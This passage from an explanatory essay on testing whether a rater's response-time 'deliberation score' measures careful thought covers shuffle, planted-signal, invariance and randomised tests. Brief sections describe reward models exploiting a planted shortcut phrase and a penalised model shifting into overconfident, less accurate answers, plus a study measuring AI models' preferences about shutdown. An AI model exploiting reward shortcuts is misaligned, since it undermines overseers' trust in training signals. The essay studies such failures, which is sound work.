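A strong baseline can rule out only the rival explanations that the company has data on, and only as far as those data are accurate. Adding rater IDs can hide real differences in care between raters. But if a gain survives the IDs, lasting differences between raters, such as age, can't explain it by themselves. The gain must involve differences between the same rater's slow and quick choices, which might still come from difficult prompts.

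### Splits by rater, group and time

The company can also test the score on raters whose comparisons were all left out of training. This shows whether the score works only by identifying raters in the training data, as demographic attributes mostly did in Orlikowski and colleagues' study. The number of new raters limits the precision of the result, so a test on 100,000 comparisons from 50 new raters still provides evidence about only 50 people.

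The company can check for a group proxy by calculating the gain within each group. In World B, the deliberation score lowers the loss by 0.021 nats across the whole pool but does not lower it among raters over forty or younger raters, because slow and quick raters of the same age choose alike. If age is unrelated to speed and choice in World A, the gain there is 0.021 nats in both groups. This check works only for groups the company has recorded.

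Separate results for each person also show whether the score makes predictions worse for some of them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of learning personal preferences. In one dataset, one of eight simulated users agreed with the majority in only 33% of comparisons. A model trained on everyone's pooled choices predicted this user's preferences poorly. An average over all eight users could easily hide that poor performance.

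Training on earlier comparisons and testing on later ones guards against information from the future. It also shows whether the gain depended on something temporary, such as an old version of the rating screen.

None of these splits can reveal a leak that affects all the data. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found one in the published code for LoRe, a method for personalising reward models. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so only the rejected answers had brackets and extra quotation marks. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59% when the researchers gave both answers the same format. Testing on new raters or later months would have missed the problem because those data would have had the same brackets.

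A check against people's own consistency might have exposed it. Dong and colleagues point out that the room for personalisation lies between the accuracy of a model that treats everyone alike and the consistency of each person's choices. Suppose a rater picks A with probability p. Two independent choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best possible prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If raters repeat a share *a* of their choices, a model that knows only the rater and the comparison can therefore be right at most this often:

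(1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. If that means people repeat 90% of their choices, the limit on accuracy is about 95%, so a developer who sees 98% should look for a leak. The company could estimate *a* from the repeated items that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

### Shuffle tests

In a *shuffle test*, the company gives each comparison the deliberation score of another comparison, without retraining the model. If predictions get no worse, the model was not using the link between a comparison and its own score, so the gain must have come from something else, such as the extra parameters.

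Restricting the swaps makes the test more specific. If the score predicts only because it reflects answer length, swapping scores between comparisons with similar answer lengths will reduce its predictive power very little. The same is true of swaps among one rater's comparisons if the score predicts only because it identifies the rater.

However, the increase in loss from shuffling is a poor measure of how useful the score is. In World A, the model's loss is 0.652 with the right scores and 0.694 with shuffled ones, an increase of 0.042 nats. A model that never had the score has a loss of 0.673, so the real gain is only 0.021 nats, half as much. The shuffled loss is higher than 0.673 because the trained model still relies on the scores after shuffling has made them misleading.

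In a study of recommender systems, *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling can worsen predictions even more when there is no gain at all. Some systems that recommend short videos learn how much weight each user gives to a video's images, sound and text. Their developers report better recommendations and credit the personal weights, but using images, sound and text with the same weights for everyone might produce the same improvement.

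Zheng and colleagues rebuilt six versions of this idea on the same basic system. The system represents each user and each video as a list of numbers learned from viewing histories. It predicts a user's interest from how well the two lists match, plus a weighted sum of scores for the video's content. The versions differed only in how they produced the weights.

They compared each version with a system that used one set of weights for all users, and with a copy of itself in which each user had the weights of another, similarly active user. They swapped the weights after training because a system trained with swapped weights would have adapted to them.

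On three video datasets, the shared weights improved accuracy in ranking pairs of videos by 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points over a system that ignored content. Personal weights brought no consistent further gain, and no version beat the shared weights on every dataset and measure. Four of the results for KuaiRand-27K, a dataset with 27,285 users, show why one needs both comparisons:

| How the system produces personal weights | Accuracy compared with shared weights | Accuracy lost when users swap weights |
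|---|---|---|
| Attention, using the system's list for each user | −0.69 | 4.64 |
| Attention, using a separate list | −0.50 | 0.02 |
| Small neural network, using the system's list | +0.29 | 3.15 |
| Small neural network, using a separate list | +0.26 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the version with separate weights for each user was 0.69 points less accurate than the one with shared weights. Yet swapping the weights between users lowered its accuracy by 4.64 points, more than the entire gain from using content. Someone who ran only this shuffle test would conclude that the weights captured something important about each user.

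The cause was the system's architecture. This version calculated a user's weights from the same list of numbers that it used to match the user with videos, so during training the weights became entangled with the rest of the user's predictions. Swapping the weights disrupted those predictions even though the weights had added nothing useful. When Zheng and colleagues calculated the weights from a separate list, the drop in performance from swapping almost vanished, and the version still did worse than shared weights. The same change had less effect on the other two video datasets, where the drop shrank from 1.20 to 0.43 points and from 1.29 to 0.88, so entanglement may not be the whole explanation there.

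The version in the bottom row has the opposite problem. It slightly outperformed the shared weights, but giving users one another's weights made almost no difference. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's extra capacity. That is plausible but unproven, since adding the same amount of capacity to the shared weights did not improve accuracy.

They recommend that anyone who claims a benefit from personal weights report both comparisons and show a significant advantage over shared weights on at least two independent datasets. The version in the third row shows why one dataset isn't enough. It significantly beat shared weights on two other measures of ranking quality and performed badly when users swapped weights, but it had no advantage on either of the other video datasets.

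The corresponding tests for the company are whether adding the deliberation score improves on its best model without the score, and whether predictions get worse when the scores are shuffled. If both happen, the score probably gives the model useful information about the comparison it came from. That information could still be about age, since Worlds A and B pass both tests equally well.

### Planted-signal tests

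A check may find no effect because the method can't detect one. To test for this, the company could run a *planted-signal test*, in which it alters the recorded choices so that careful thought has a known effect on them, then sees whether its analysis finds the effect. It could also plant a rival explanation by simulating choices that depend only on answer length. If the deliberation score still seems to improve predictions of those choices after the company controls for length, the control isn't working.

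Zheng and colleagues gave each user a randomly chosen favourite type of content, increased its influence by 25% to 100%, and then tried to recover that favourite from the system's learned weights. On KuaiRand-27K, the AUC rose from 0.64 for the weakest planted preference to 1.00 for the strongest. On MicroLens-100K and a shopping dataset, the weakest preference gave AUCs of 0.50 and 0.51, no better than guessing. The test supports the conclusion that any real preferences were weaker than the planted ones the system could detect. This is narrower than the researchers' own conclusion, that personal weights didn't help because there was no signal to find.

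Eldagla and colleagues used planted signals to interpret a null result for preference models. Their model gives user u the following reward for answer y to prompt x:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w + d_u)

Here e(x, y) is the list of numbers an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and answer. V contains a few directions in which answers can differ, w contains the weights that all users share, and d_u is the difference between user u's weights and the shared ones. Setting every d_u to zero produces a model that treats all users alike, and comparing it with the full model shows what the personal terms add.

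Eldagla and colleagues applied this test to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Community Alignment has 3,603 raters from five countries, who were told to judge by their own opinions instead of an external standard. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 of these raters, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The personal terms changed accuracy on held-out comparisons by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, indistinguishable from zero. The result did not change when they restricted the analysis to raters with at least 200 or 250 comparisons, or when they removed the penalty that kept the personal terms small. On both datasets, the direction fitted to a user predicted that user's choices about as well as the direction fitted to someone else.

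The same method worked when the researchers planted preferences in the data. They invented 60 users with contrasting tastes and generated their choices among 1,200 answers. A user's own direction predicted those choices more accurately than another user's direction did, by 40 percentage points. The researchers also planted opposite tastes in two groups of users in PRISM's real data, which raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83. The method can therefore detect some kinds of individual preference, even with as few comparisons per person as PRISM has.

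This doesn't prove that real individual preferences are absent, because the planted ones were probably much easier to find. In the invented data, users disagreed about 37% of pairs of answers, and the researchers left out comparisons on which a user was nearly indifferent. For PRISM, they report results for two strengths of planted preference, and the method already worked well at the weaker one, so the weakest preference it could detect is unknown. The method also looks for tastes that stay the same across prompts, so it might miss a rater who likes detail in medical advice and brevity in jokes.

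Chen and colleagues show that real preferences can be almost invisible in data like these. Their statistical model of PRISM found stable differences in how strongly people reward long answers. These differences had a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with an average effect of 0.23. Yet when they estimated people's tastes for various features separately from two random halves of each person's conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated only 0.02 on average. They then simulated people who really did differ by the estimated amounts and found correlations of 0.006 to 0.044. With a median of six conversations per person, then, real differences would hardly show up in estimates for individuals. (The evidence that the differences are real depends on the model's assumptions. A method with weaker assumptions gave a range for the length preference that included zero.)

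*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) did improve predictions on Community Alignment with another method, which learns a separate set of weights for each rater over subjective features of the answers. The null result is good evidence that one kind of personal term adds little on these datasets, but much weaker evidence about how much people's preferences differ.

### Correcting for measurement error

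A control that contains errors removes only part of a confound, as the heat ratings did. Suppose the company in World B guesses its raters' ages from their profiles and puts 80% of them in the right age group. When it adds these guesses to the model, the deliberation score still lowers the loss by 0.010 nats, about half the original gain. There would be no gain left if the company had a perfect record of age.

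The company can estimate this effect by checking the true ages of a small sample. Once it knows that 80% of its guesses are right, it can calculate that age alone would leave a gain of 0.010. A remaining gain of that size is no evidence of careful thought, but a clearly larger one would be evidence that age isn't the full explanation. The calculation assumes that errors in guessing age are unrelated to speed, so the company has to adjust it if it misjudges the ages of slow raters more often.

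There is no true record of a prompt's difficulty to check against, so the company would need ratings from several people and the structural equation models that Westfall and Yarkoni recommend.

The recorded choices also contain errors. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates them with an algorithm that alternates between inferring the true preference in each comparison and estimating how often each rater departs from it. If the company used the resulting reliability scores to measure care, a careful rater with unusual tastes could look unreliable, because the algorithm assumes that each comparison has one true preference.

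No such correction can deal with a rival that nobody has measured.

### Measurement invariance

A measure has *measurement invariance* if it works the same way in different groups. Suppose the deliberation score, in seconds, depends on careful thought as follows:

score = a + b × care + error

Invariance requires the same b in every group, so that a given increase in care raises the score by the same amount. To compare average scores between groups, the company also needs the same a. If b is 10 for everyone but a is 40 for first-language readers and 60 for second-language readers, a second-language reader with a care level of 0 and a first-language reader with a care level of 2 both score 60. If the company gives more weight to everyone who scores above 55, even the most careless second-language readers will get more weight.

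The company can't test this with the deliberation score alone, because if second-language readers take 20 seconds longer on average, they may be reading more slowly or taking more care. It needs several signs of care, such as how often raters scroll back to the prompt or open a link to check a fact. It can then fit a model in which care explains what these signs have in common, and check whether the fit gets clearly worse when a and b are forced to be equal across groups. At least some of the signs must work the same way in both groups, or the groups can't be compared on a common scale.

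The score could improve the preference model more in one group than in the other because the groups value accuracy differently, even if it measures care equally well in both. Comparing the improvements therefore can't by itself show whether the score measures care better in one group.

An invariance test can rule out the possibility that the score measures different things in different groups. It can't establish that the score measures care in any of them, because a score that measured reading speed the same way in every group would also pass.

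### A matrix for the deliberation score

Campbell and Fiske's matrix can address that last problem, but it is the most expensive check because it needs a second way to measure careful thought. Suppose the company gave all its raters an entry test when it hired them. The test had an untimed part in which they looked for factual errors, and a reading part that counted how many lines they finished in three minutes. The company also has timing logs, which provide each rater's average deliberation score and the seconds per word they spent on the instructions. It reverses the line count so that higher values mean slower reading in both measures. These are the invented correlations, with reliabilities in brackets:

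| | Care, logs (deliberation score) | Slow reading, logs | Care, entry test | Slow reading, entry test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, logs (deliberation score) | (0.90) | | | |
| Slow reading, logs | 0.70 | (0.88) | | |
| Care, entry test | **0.25** | 0.10 | (0.75) | |
| Slow reading, entry test | 0.55 | **0.65** | 0.05 | (0.80) |

The two measures of slow reading agree fairly well (0.65), but the two measures of care do not (0.25). The deliberation score correlates much more strongly with slow reading on the entry test (0.55) than with care on the same test. Random error can't explain the difference, since correcting for it changes the correlations only to 0.65 and 0.30. The score also correlates 0.70 with slow reading in the logs, partly because both come from the same clock. Judging by these figures, the score mainly measures how slowly people read.

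The company could try to repair the score by using the entry test to remove the part that reading speed predicts. This would raise the score's correlation with care only from 0.25 to 0.27, so most of what remained would still reflect something other than care.

If the deliberation score had passed, the result would have depended on how good the entry test was. Raters who know the subject may spot more errors and also take longer because they think of more objections. The matrix also can't rule out distraction, because it doesn't include a measure of it.

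The second measure has to come from a different kind of method. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five question formats to ask AI models how they regarded 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations. Choosing between two outcomes and predicting that choice gave almost identical results (a correlation of 0.99). Two formats in which a model could collect points for a rising penalty correlated 0.86 with each other. But the choices between outcomes correlated only 0.01 and −0.29 with these two formats. A researcher who used two formats of the same kind would have found strong agreement and missed the disagreement between kinds. A company that compared two scores from the same clock could make the same mistake.

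Existing preference data sometimes allow a partial version of the matrix. Before rating any answers, PRISM's participants said how important attributes such as creativity and safety were to them. Chen and colleagues found that people who valued an attribute gave higher ratings to chatbots that other participants considered strong on it, with an average coefficient of 0.93 rating points. When the researchers paired each stated priority with a different attribute, the average was −0.06, which is evidence that the priorities were specific to their own attributes. But they found no reliable relation when they used features of the text to represent the attributes, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. This may be because most of those features had little connection with how people perceived the attributes.

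### Updating the probability

The predictive gain raised the probability that the deliberation score measures careful thought from 0.20 to 0.27. Suppose true measures pass the matrix test 70% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. A pass would multiply the odds by 7, from 0.375 to 2.63, and raise the probability to about 0.72. The score failed the test in the invented matrix, which multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9 and lowers the probability to 0.11.

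The figure of 0.72 assumes that false measures that lower the loss are no more likely to pass the test than other false measures. This is fairly plausible for the matrix, because it doesn't use the raters' choices. But subject knowledge could both improve predictions and help raters find errors in the entry test. If false measures that lowered the loss passed 30% of the time, a pass would raise the probability only to 0.47.

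The shuffle test is far from independent of the original gain in predictive power, because almost any signal that produces a real gain will also make predictions worse when the company shuffles it. If, among signals that have lowered the loss, 99% of those that measure the intended construct pass the test and 97% of the others do too, a pass raises the probability that a signal measures the construct from 0.27 to only 0.28.

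## Which experiments would show that the signal follows the construct?

Worlds A and B produce identical data as long as the company only observes its raters, but different data once it changes how carefully they think. Suppose it randomly gives half of the raters an incentive that raises the share of careful raters in that group from 50% to 80%. In World A, careful raters are slow 75% of the time and careless ones 25% of the time. If care slows them down, the share of slow raters in the group rises from 50% to 65%, and the share of accurate choices rises from 60% to 72%. In World B, age drives both speed and choice. The incentive doesn't change anyone's age, so the shares stay at 50% and 60%.

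Because a coin flip determines who gets the incentive, the two groups have roughly the same mix of ages, first languages and office computers. They also match on average in anything nobody recorded.

When 80% of raters are careful, they differ less in care, so the predictive gain from the deliberation score also falls in World A, from 0.021 nats to 0.011. In World B it stays at 0.021. A smaller gain would therefore support the company's reading here, if the company had predicted it.

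### Changing how carefully people think

To run this experiment, the company needs to make raters more careful and check, without using the clock, that it succeeded. It could stop the clock when the rater chooses, then ask the rater to mark any factual errors in the two answers and pay a bonus for each correct mark. The bonus doesn't depend on the choice, so raters don't earn more by picking the answer they think the company wants. The number of errors marked shows whether the bonus made raters more careful. Without this check, an unchanged deliberation score could mean either that the score is poor or that the bonus was too small.

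If the score and the accuracy of choices both rise, care affects the score, but the score could still mostly reflect something else. Suppose raters' habitual times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds and the bonus adds 8 seconds on average. With 300 raters in each group, the company would easily detect the increase. Yet most of the difference between a habitually slow rater and a habitually quick one would have other causes, such as reading speed.

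A time limit tests the link in the other direction. It lowers the deliberation score by definition, so the company can learn only from its effect on the choices. Extra time may not help much. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy among 391 people taking the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Comparing chatbot answers is a different task, but the company shouldn't assume that slow raters spend the extra seconds thinking.

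### Response time as strength of preference

An experiment on care must also deal with the opposite reading of response times, on which a long time marks a near tie. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version of the drift-diffusion model with two quantities. The strength of preference, r, is the difference in reward between the answers. The barrier, a, is the amount of evidence a person needs before choosing, so it represents caution. The model gives:

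P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Time is in arbitrary units and excludes reading.

| | Caution (a) | Strength (r) | Probability of choosing the better answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| More caution | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.93 |
| Near tie | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

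Near ties and greater caution both lengthen the response, but only caution makes choices more predictable. If the bonus also made choices more predictable, near ties would be a poor explanation for the longer response.

Sawarni and colleagues assume that every rater has the same known level of caution and the same reward function, which rules out the differences that the company wants to measure. Under these assumptions, they can code a choice as +1 or −1 and estimate r by dividing the average choice by the average time. For the cautious rater in the table, this gives 0.96/1.93, or 0.5, although the true strength is 1. A rater who was twice as cautious as the others would appear to care half as much.

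Their experiments don't test this assumption, because they simulated the response times. In the largest one, they used an existing scoring model to simulate both choices and response times for a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than one that used choices alone, which is good evidence that it works if people behave as the model describes. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) finds that response times add most when preferences are strong. People then make nearly the same choice every time, so their choices reveal little about how strong the preference is.

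Kaufmann and colleagues tested real response times from 227 crowdworkers in the MultiPref dataset. They ranked comparisons by speed within groups that had the same rater and texts of similar length, then trained a reward model to reproduce both the rankings and the choices. It predicted 72.4% of held-out majority choices, compared with 70.9% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Random rankings gave 72.2%, so response times accounted for little, if any, of the gain. The ordinary model reached 74.2% when trained for two passes over the data instead of three.

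On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the model with real rankings scored 47.2 and the model with random rankings scored 47.7, both below the ordinary model's 52.6. The method can use a better signal, since the model with rankings based on agreement between four annotators scored 55.6. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the problem was the recorded times, which included time spent on extra ratings and written justifications.

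### Changing a rival cause

The company can also change something that should not affect how its score is interpreted, and check that the interpretation stays the same. Krajbich and colleagues did this with a game in which four players each receive 40 units of money and may contribute some to a common pot. Each unit contributed pays 0.5 units to every player. An influential earlier study had found that quick players contributed more, which its researchers took as a sign that generosity is intuitive.

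Krajbich and colleagues added versions in which each unit paid 0.9 or 0.3 to every player. The earlier correlation appeared in one of the three versions, disappeared in another and reversed in the third. If speed revealed intuition, people would have to be intuitively generous at one payoff and intuitively selfish at another. It is much more plausible that people choose quickly when one option is clearly more attractive. These results don't rule out an intuitive leaning towards generosity, which experiments with time pressure might still reveal.

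Answer length is the obvious alternative explanation to test for the deliberation score. The company could add sentences that carry no new information to both answers in randomly chosen pairs. Raters would take longer to read these answers, so the company would first have to subtract the expected reading time. If the adjusted score still rose although raters marked no more errors, the score would partly measure length.

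Recorded time can also change without any change in thought. The experiment in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* added a delay of about three seconds to half its trials. If the company's clock included a similar delay from a slow network connection, the extra time would look like careful thought.

### Editing what a reward model reads

Similar experiments are much easier with reward models, because researchers can edit an answer and score it again. Here the signal is the reward, and the construct is the answer's quality.

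Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, created a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in a training set. The phrase then appeared only in the preferred answer in 64% of pairs, and only in the rejected one in 4%. An ideal predictor using only the phrase would gain 0.32 nats, about fifteen times the deliberation score's gain, even though the phrase is unrelated to quality. The gain would also appear in held-out data with the same pattern.

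In the test data, the researchers instead added the phrase to preferred and rejected answers at the same rate, 30%. A standard reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than when they trained and tested it without the phrase. Their own model, which tries to separate information relevant to preferences from everything else, lost only 1.7 points. On four outside benchmarks, the standard model lost an average of 5.8 points and theirs lost 1.1, although on one benchmark their model lost 3.6 points and a rival method only 0.4. Some of the losses may occur because a model that can rely on the phrase in training learns less about quality, not just because the phrase misleads it during the test.

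Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, tested the effect of length by lengthening good answers, shortening the lengthened versions, and writing other long versions that drifted slightly off topic. A model that ignores length should choose the lengthened and shortened versions about equally often. A standard model split them 75 to 25, which the researchers attribute to length bias. Their new model, which also uses an estimate of how well an answer reflects the prompt, split them 52 to 48.

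A model that scored answers at random would pass this test too, so the off-topic version is essential. The standard model preferred the on-topic answer in 50.0% of pairs, no better than guessing, and the new model did so in 64.2%. The new model was therefore less sensitive to length and more sensitive to relevance. The evidence is limited, because these figures cover only the helpfulness portion of a set of 300 answers, and the new model still chose the off-topic version in more than a third of pairs.

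### Rewriting twice

One problem with such tests is that an edit rarely changes only one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that the language model GPT-4o almost always corrected typos when they asked it to change something else. In one example, a film review full of typos began with a vowel and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Anyone who treated this as a test of the first letter would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, when the corrected typos could also explain the increase.

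Reber and colleagues' solution is to ask for a second rewrite that reverses the first. The review then began with a vowel again but still had no typos, and its reward was −5.6. For texts that originally have the attribute, the estimated effect is the average of:

reward of the second rewrite − reward of the first rewrite

For texts that originally lack it, the subtraction runs the other way. In this example the estimate is zero, which is surely right.

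The method is unbiased if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to the reward whether or not the text has the attribute. These assumptions are plausible for typos but less so for length, because a rewriter may add examples when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. The estimate would then combine the effect of length with the effect of the examples. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that judging the quality of the rewrites is partly subjective, because nobody has a perfect rewrite to compare them with.

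The method gave much smaller estimates of the effects of length in several leading reward models than a simple comparison of long and short answers did. Some of the models' apparent preference for length probably came from other differences between the answers.

### Negative controls

A *negative control* is an outcome that the construct should not affect. If the signal or the intervention seems to affect it, the apparent effect comes from something other than the construct. Reber and colleagues' vowel test follows the same logic, since a review's first letter should not affect a reward model's score. In reviews that began with a vowel, they added typos to a growing share of the words. As that share grew, the simple comparison and the single rewrite showed a larger penalty for vowels, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

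The company could show raters two identical answers. Careful thought gives no reason to prefer either one, so slow and quick raters should both choose the second about half the time. If slow raters chose the second more than half the time, the company would suspect that its clock was recording something other than careful thought, as with the confirmation screen.

World B would pass this test, because older raters have no more reason than younger ones to prefer one of two identical answers. Pairs that differ only in tone would be a better control for age, because care should have little effect on those choices. If slow raters consistently preferred the formal answer and the bonus did not change anyone's choice of tone, the score would seem to reflect something about who the raters are.

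### Using the model and checking the result

A further test is to use the model to train a chatbot or select its answers, then judge the results by a measure that played no part in building the model. Yang and colleagues did this with mathematics problems, checking final answers against known solutions. Before reinforcement learning, their language model solved 66.9% of the problems. They then trained copies of it with different reward models:

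| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method for filtering out irrelevant information | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points behind the standard model at predicting preferences, but the language model trained with InfoRM had a solve rate almost twenty points lower than the one trained with the standard model. As with Tien and colleagues' robots, the reward the language model received was a poor guide to how well it did the task.

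The company could have its preference model choose the best of 16 answers to several hundred prompts, with the deliberation score set to "slow", and repeat this with a model that never had the score. Fact-checkers who don't know which model chose which answer could then count the errors. If the "slow" setting led to longer answers with just as many errors, the company would have reason to stop using that setting. But fewer errors would not show that the score measures care. In World B, slow raters also favour accuracy, because more of them are over forty, so the setting would reduce errors there too.

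### When removing one bias creates another

If a test reveals a bias, the company will want to correct it and run the test again. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows why passing the second time isn't enough. Its researchers trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each token, or piece of a word, in its answers. Raising the penalty from zero to its highest level shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, so the model would have passed a test of length alone.

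However, the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and its sycophancy did not change significantly. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. The researchers describe this as pressure moving from one bias to another, but a simpler explanation may be enough, since leaving out caveats is an easy way to shorten an answer. The experiment used only one language model and one reward model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

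The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably detect the problem, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and varies only the starting language model. Depending on that model, the correction succeeds, succeeds while shifting another bias, replaces one bias with another, or goes too far. The test data are identical in all four cases, much as in Worlds A and B.

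To distinguish the cases, one can examine what the language model writes after training and measure several biases at once. The researchers recommend using at least two starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness, though this covers only the biases that someone chooses to measure. None of the 30 published papers they surveyed reported enough to establish that a correction had worked without side effects.

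The company could make the same mistake with its score. If it divided each recorded time by the number of words to remove the effect of length, the result might depend more on reading speed. It would have to repeat its other tests after each correction.

### A full study of the deliberation score

The company could combine these designs in one study:

1. It hires 600 new raters, whose choices have never been in the training data.
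2. It writes 60 pairs of answers. In 40 pairs, one answer contains a factual error that takes effort to find. In the other 20, the answers differ only in tone. The two answers in each pair have almost the same length and appear in random order.
3. It flips a coin for each rater to decide who receives the bonus for marking errors. Every rater marks errors after choosing, and the clock stops at the choice.
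4. For each comparison, it randomly sets either no time limit or a tight one that leaves just enough time to read both answers. In the comparisons without a limit, it also lengthens both answers in a random half of the pairs.
5. Before collecting any data, it publishes its predictions, its method of adjusting for length and the results that would count against it.

| What the company changes or checks | Prediction if the score measures careful thought | Result that would count against this |
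|---|---|---|
| Bonus, without a time limit | Raters mark more errors, take longer and choose accurate answers more often | They mark more errors, but the score hardly changes |
| Tight time limit | Accurate choices become less common where one answer has an error | Choices are just as accurate as without a limit |
| Longer answers | The length-adjusted score stays the same | The score rises, but raters mark no more errors |
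| Pairs that differ only in tone | Slow and quick raters choose similarly | Slow raters consistently favour one tone |

The company should predict the size of the change as well as its direction. If the marked errors indicate that the bonus raised the share of careful raters from 50% to 80%, the share of slow raters should rise by 15 percentage points in World A. With 300 raters in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points. The company could state in advance that it will abandon its claim if the rise is below 5 points. It should not be able to keep the claim afterwards by deciding that the bonus produced the wrong kind of care.

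If the score failed the test on tone, it might still measure care along with something else, because slow raters might think more carefully and also prefer formal answers. If the bonus made raters more careful without affecting their times, the score would have failed to measure the care that the bonus increased.

### Side effects of the experiment

A time limit also causes stress, and stressed raters may choose badly even when they have had enough time to think. The bonus is a useful comparison because it changes how carefully raters choose without adding a countdown. If the bonus makes choices slower and more accurate, and the limit makes them less accurate, stress cannot explain both results. The company could also repeat some of the tone pairs. Raters who contradict themselves more often under the limit, even on these simple matters of taste, are probably flustered or clicking at random.

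A time limit can also be too loose to stop people from deliberating. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of response-time research, mentions the argument that even the faster responses in an experiment may be slow enough to involve deliberation. If a limit had no effect, the company would need to know whether the limit had prevented deliberation.

The bonus may lead raters to hunt for factual errors and neglect everything else, including whether an answer is useful. The study would then show that the score responds to error-hunting, which is narrower than careful thought. Testing a second incentive, such as asking raters to explain some of their choices to a colleague later, would help show whether the result depends on the bonus.

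Some constructs can't be changed in this way. The company cannot randomly assign people to value honesty, or to have grown up in a religious family. It could ask raters to answer as if they valued honesty above everything else, but this would test how well they play a role. Occasionally random assignment happens without the company's involvement, for instance when a lottery decides who gets a place on a training course that changes people's views. Without such an event, a claim that a signal measures someone's values has to rest on predicted patterns and agreement with other measures, and it remains more open to rival explanations involving things nobody has measured.
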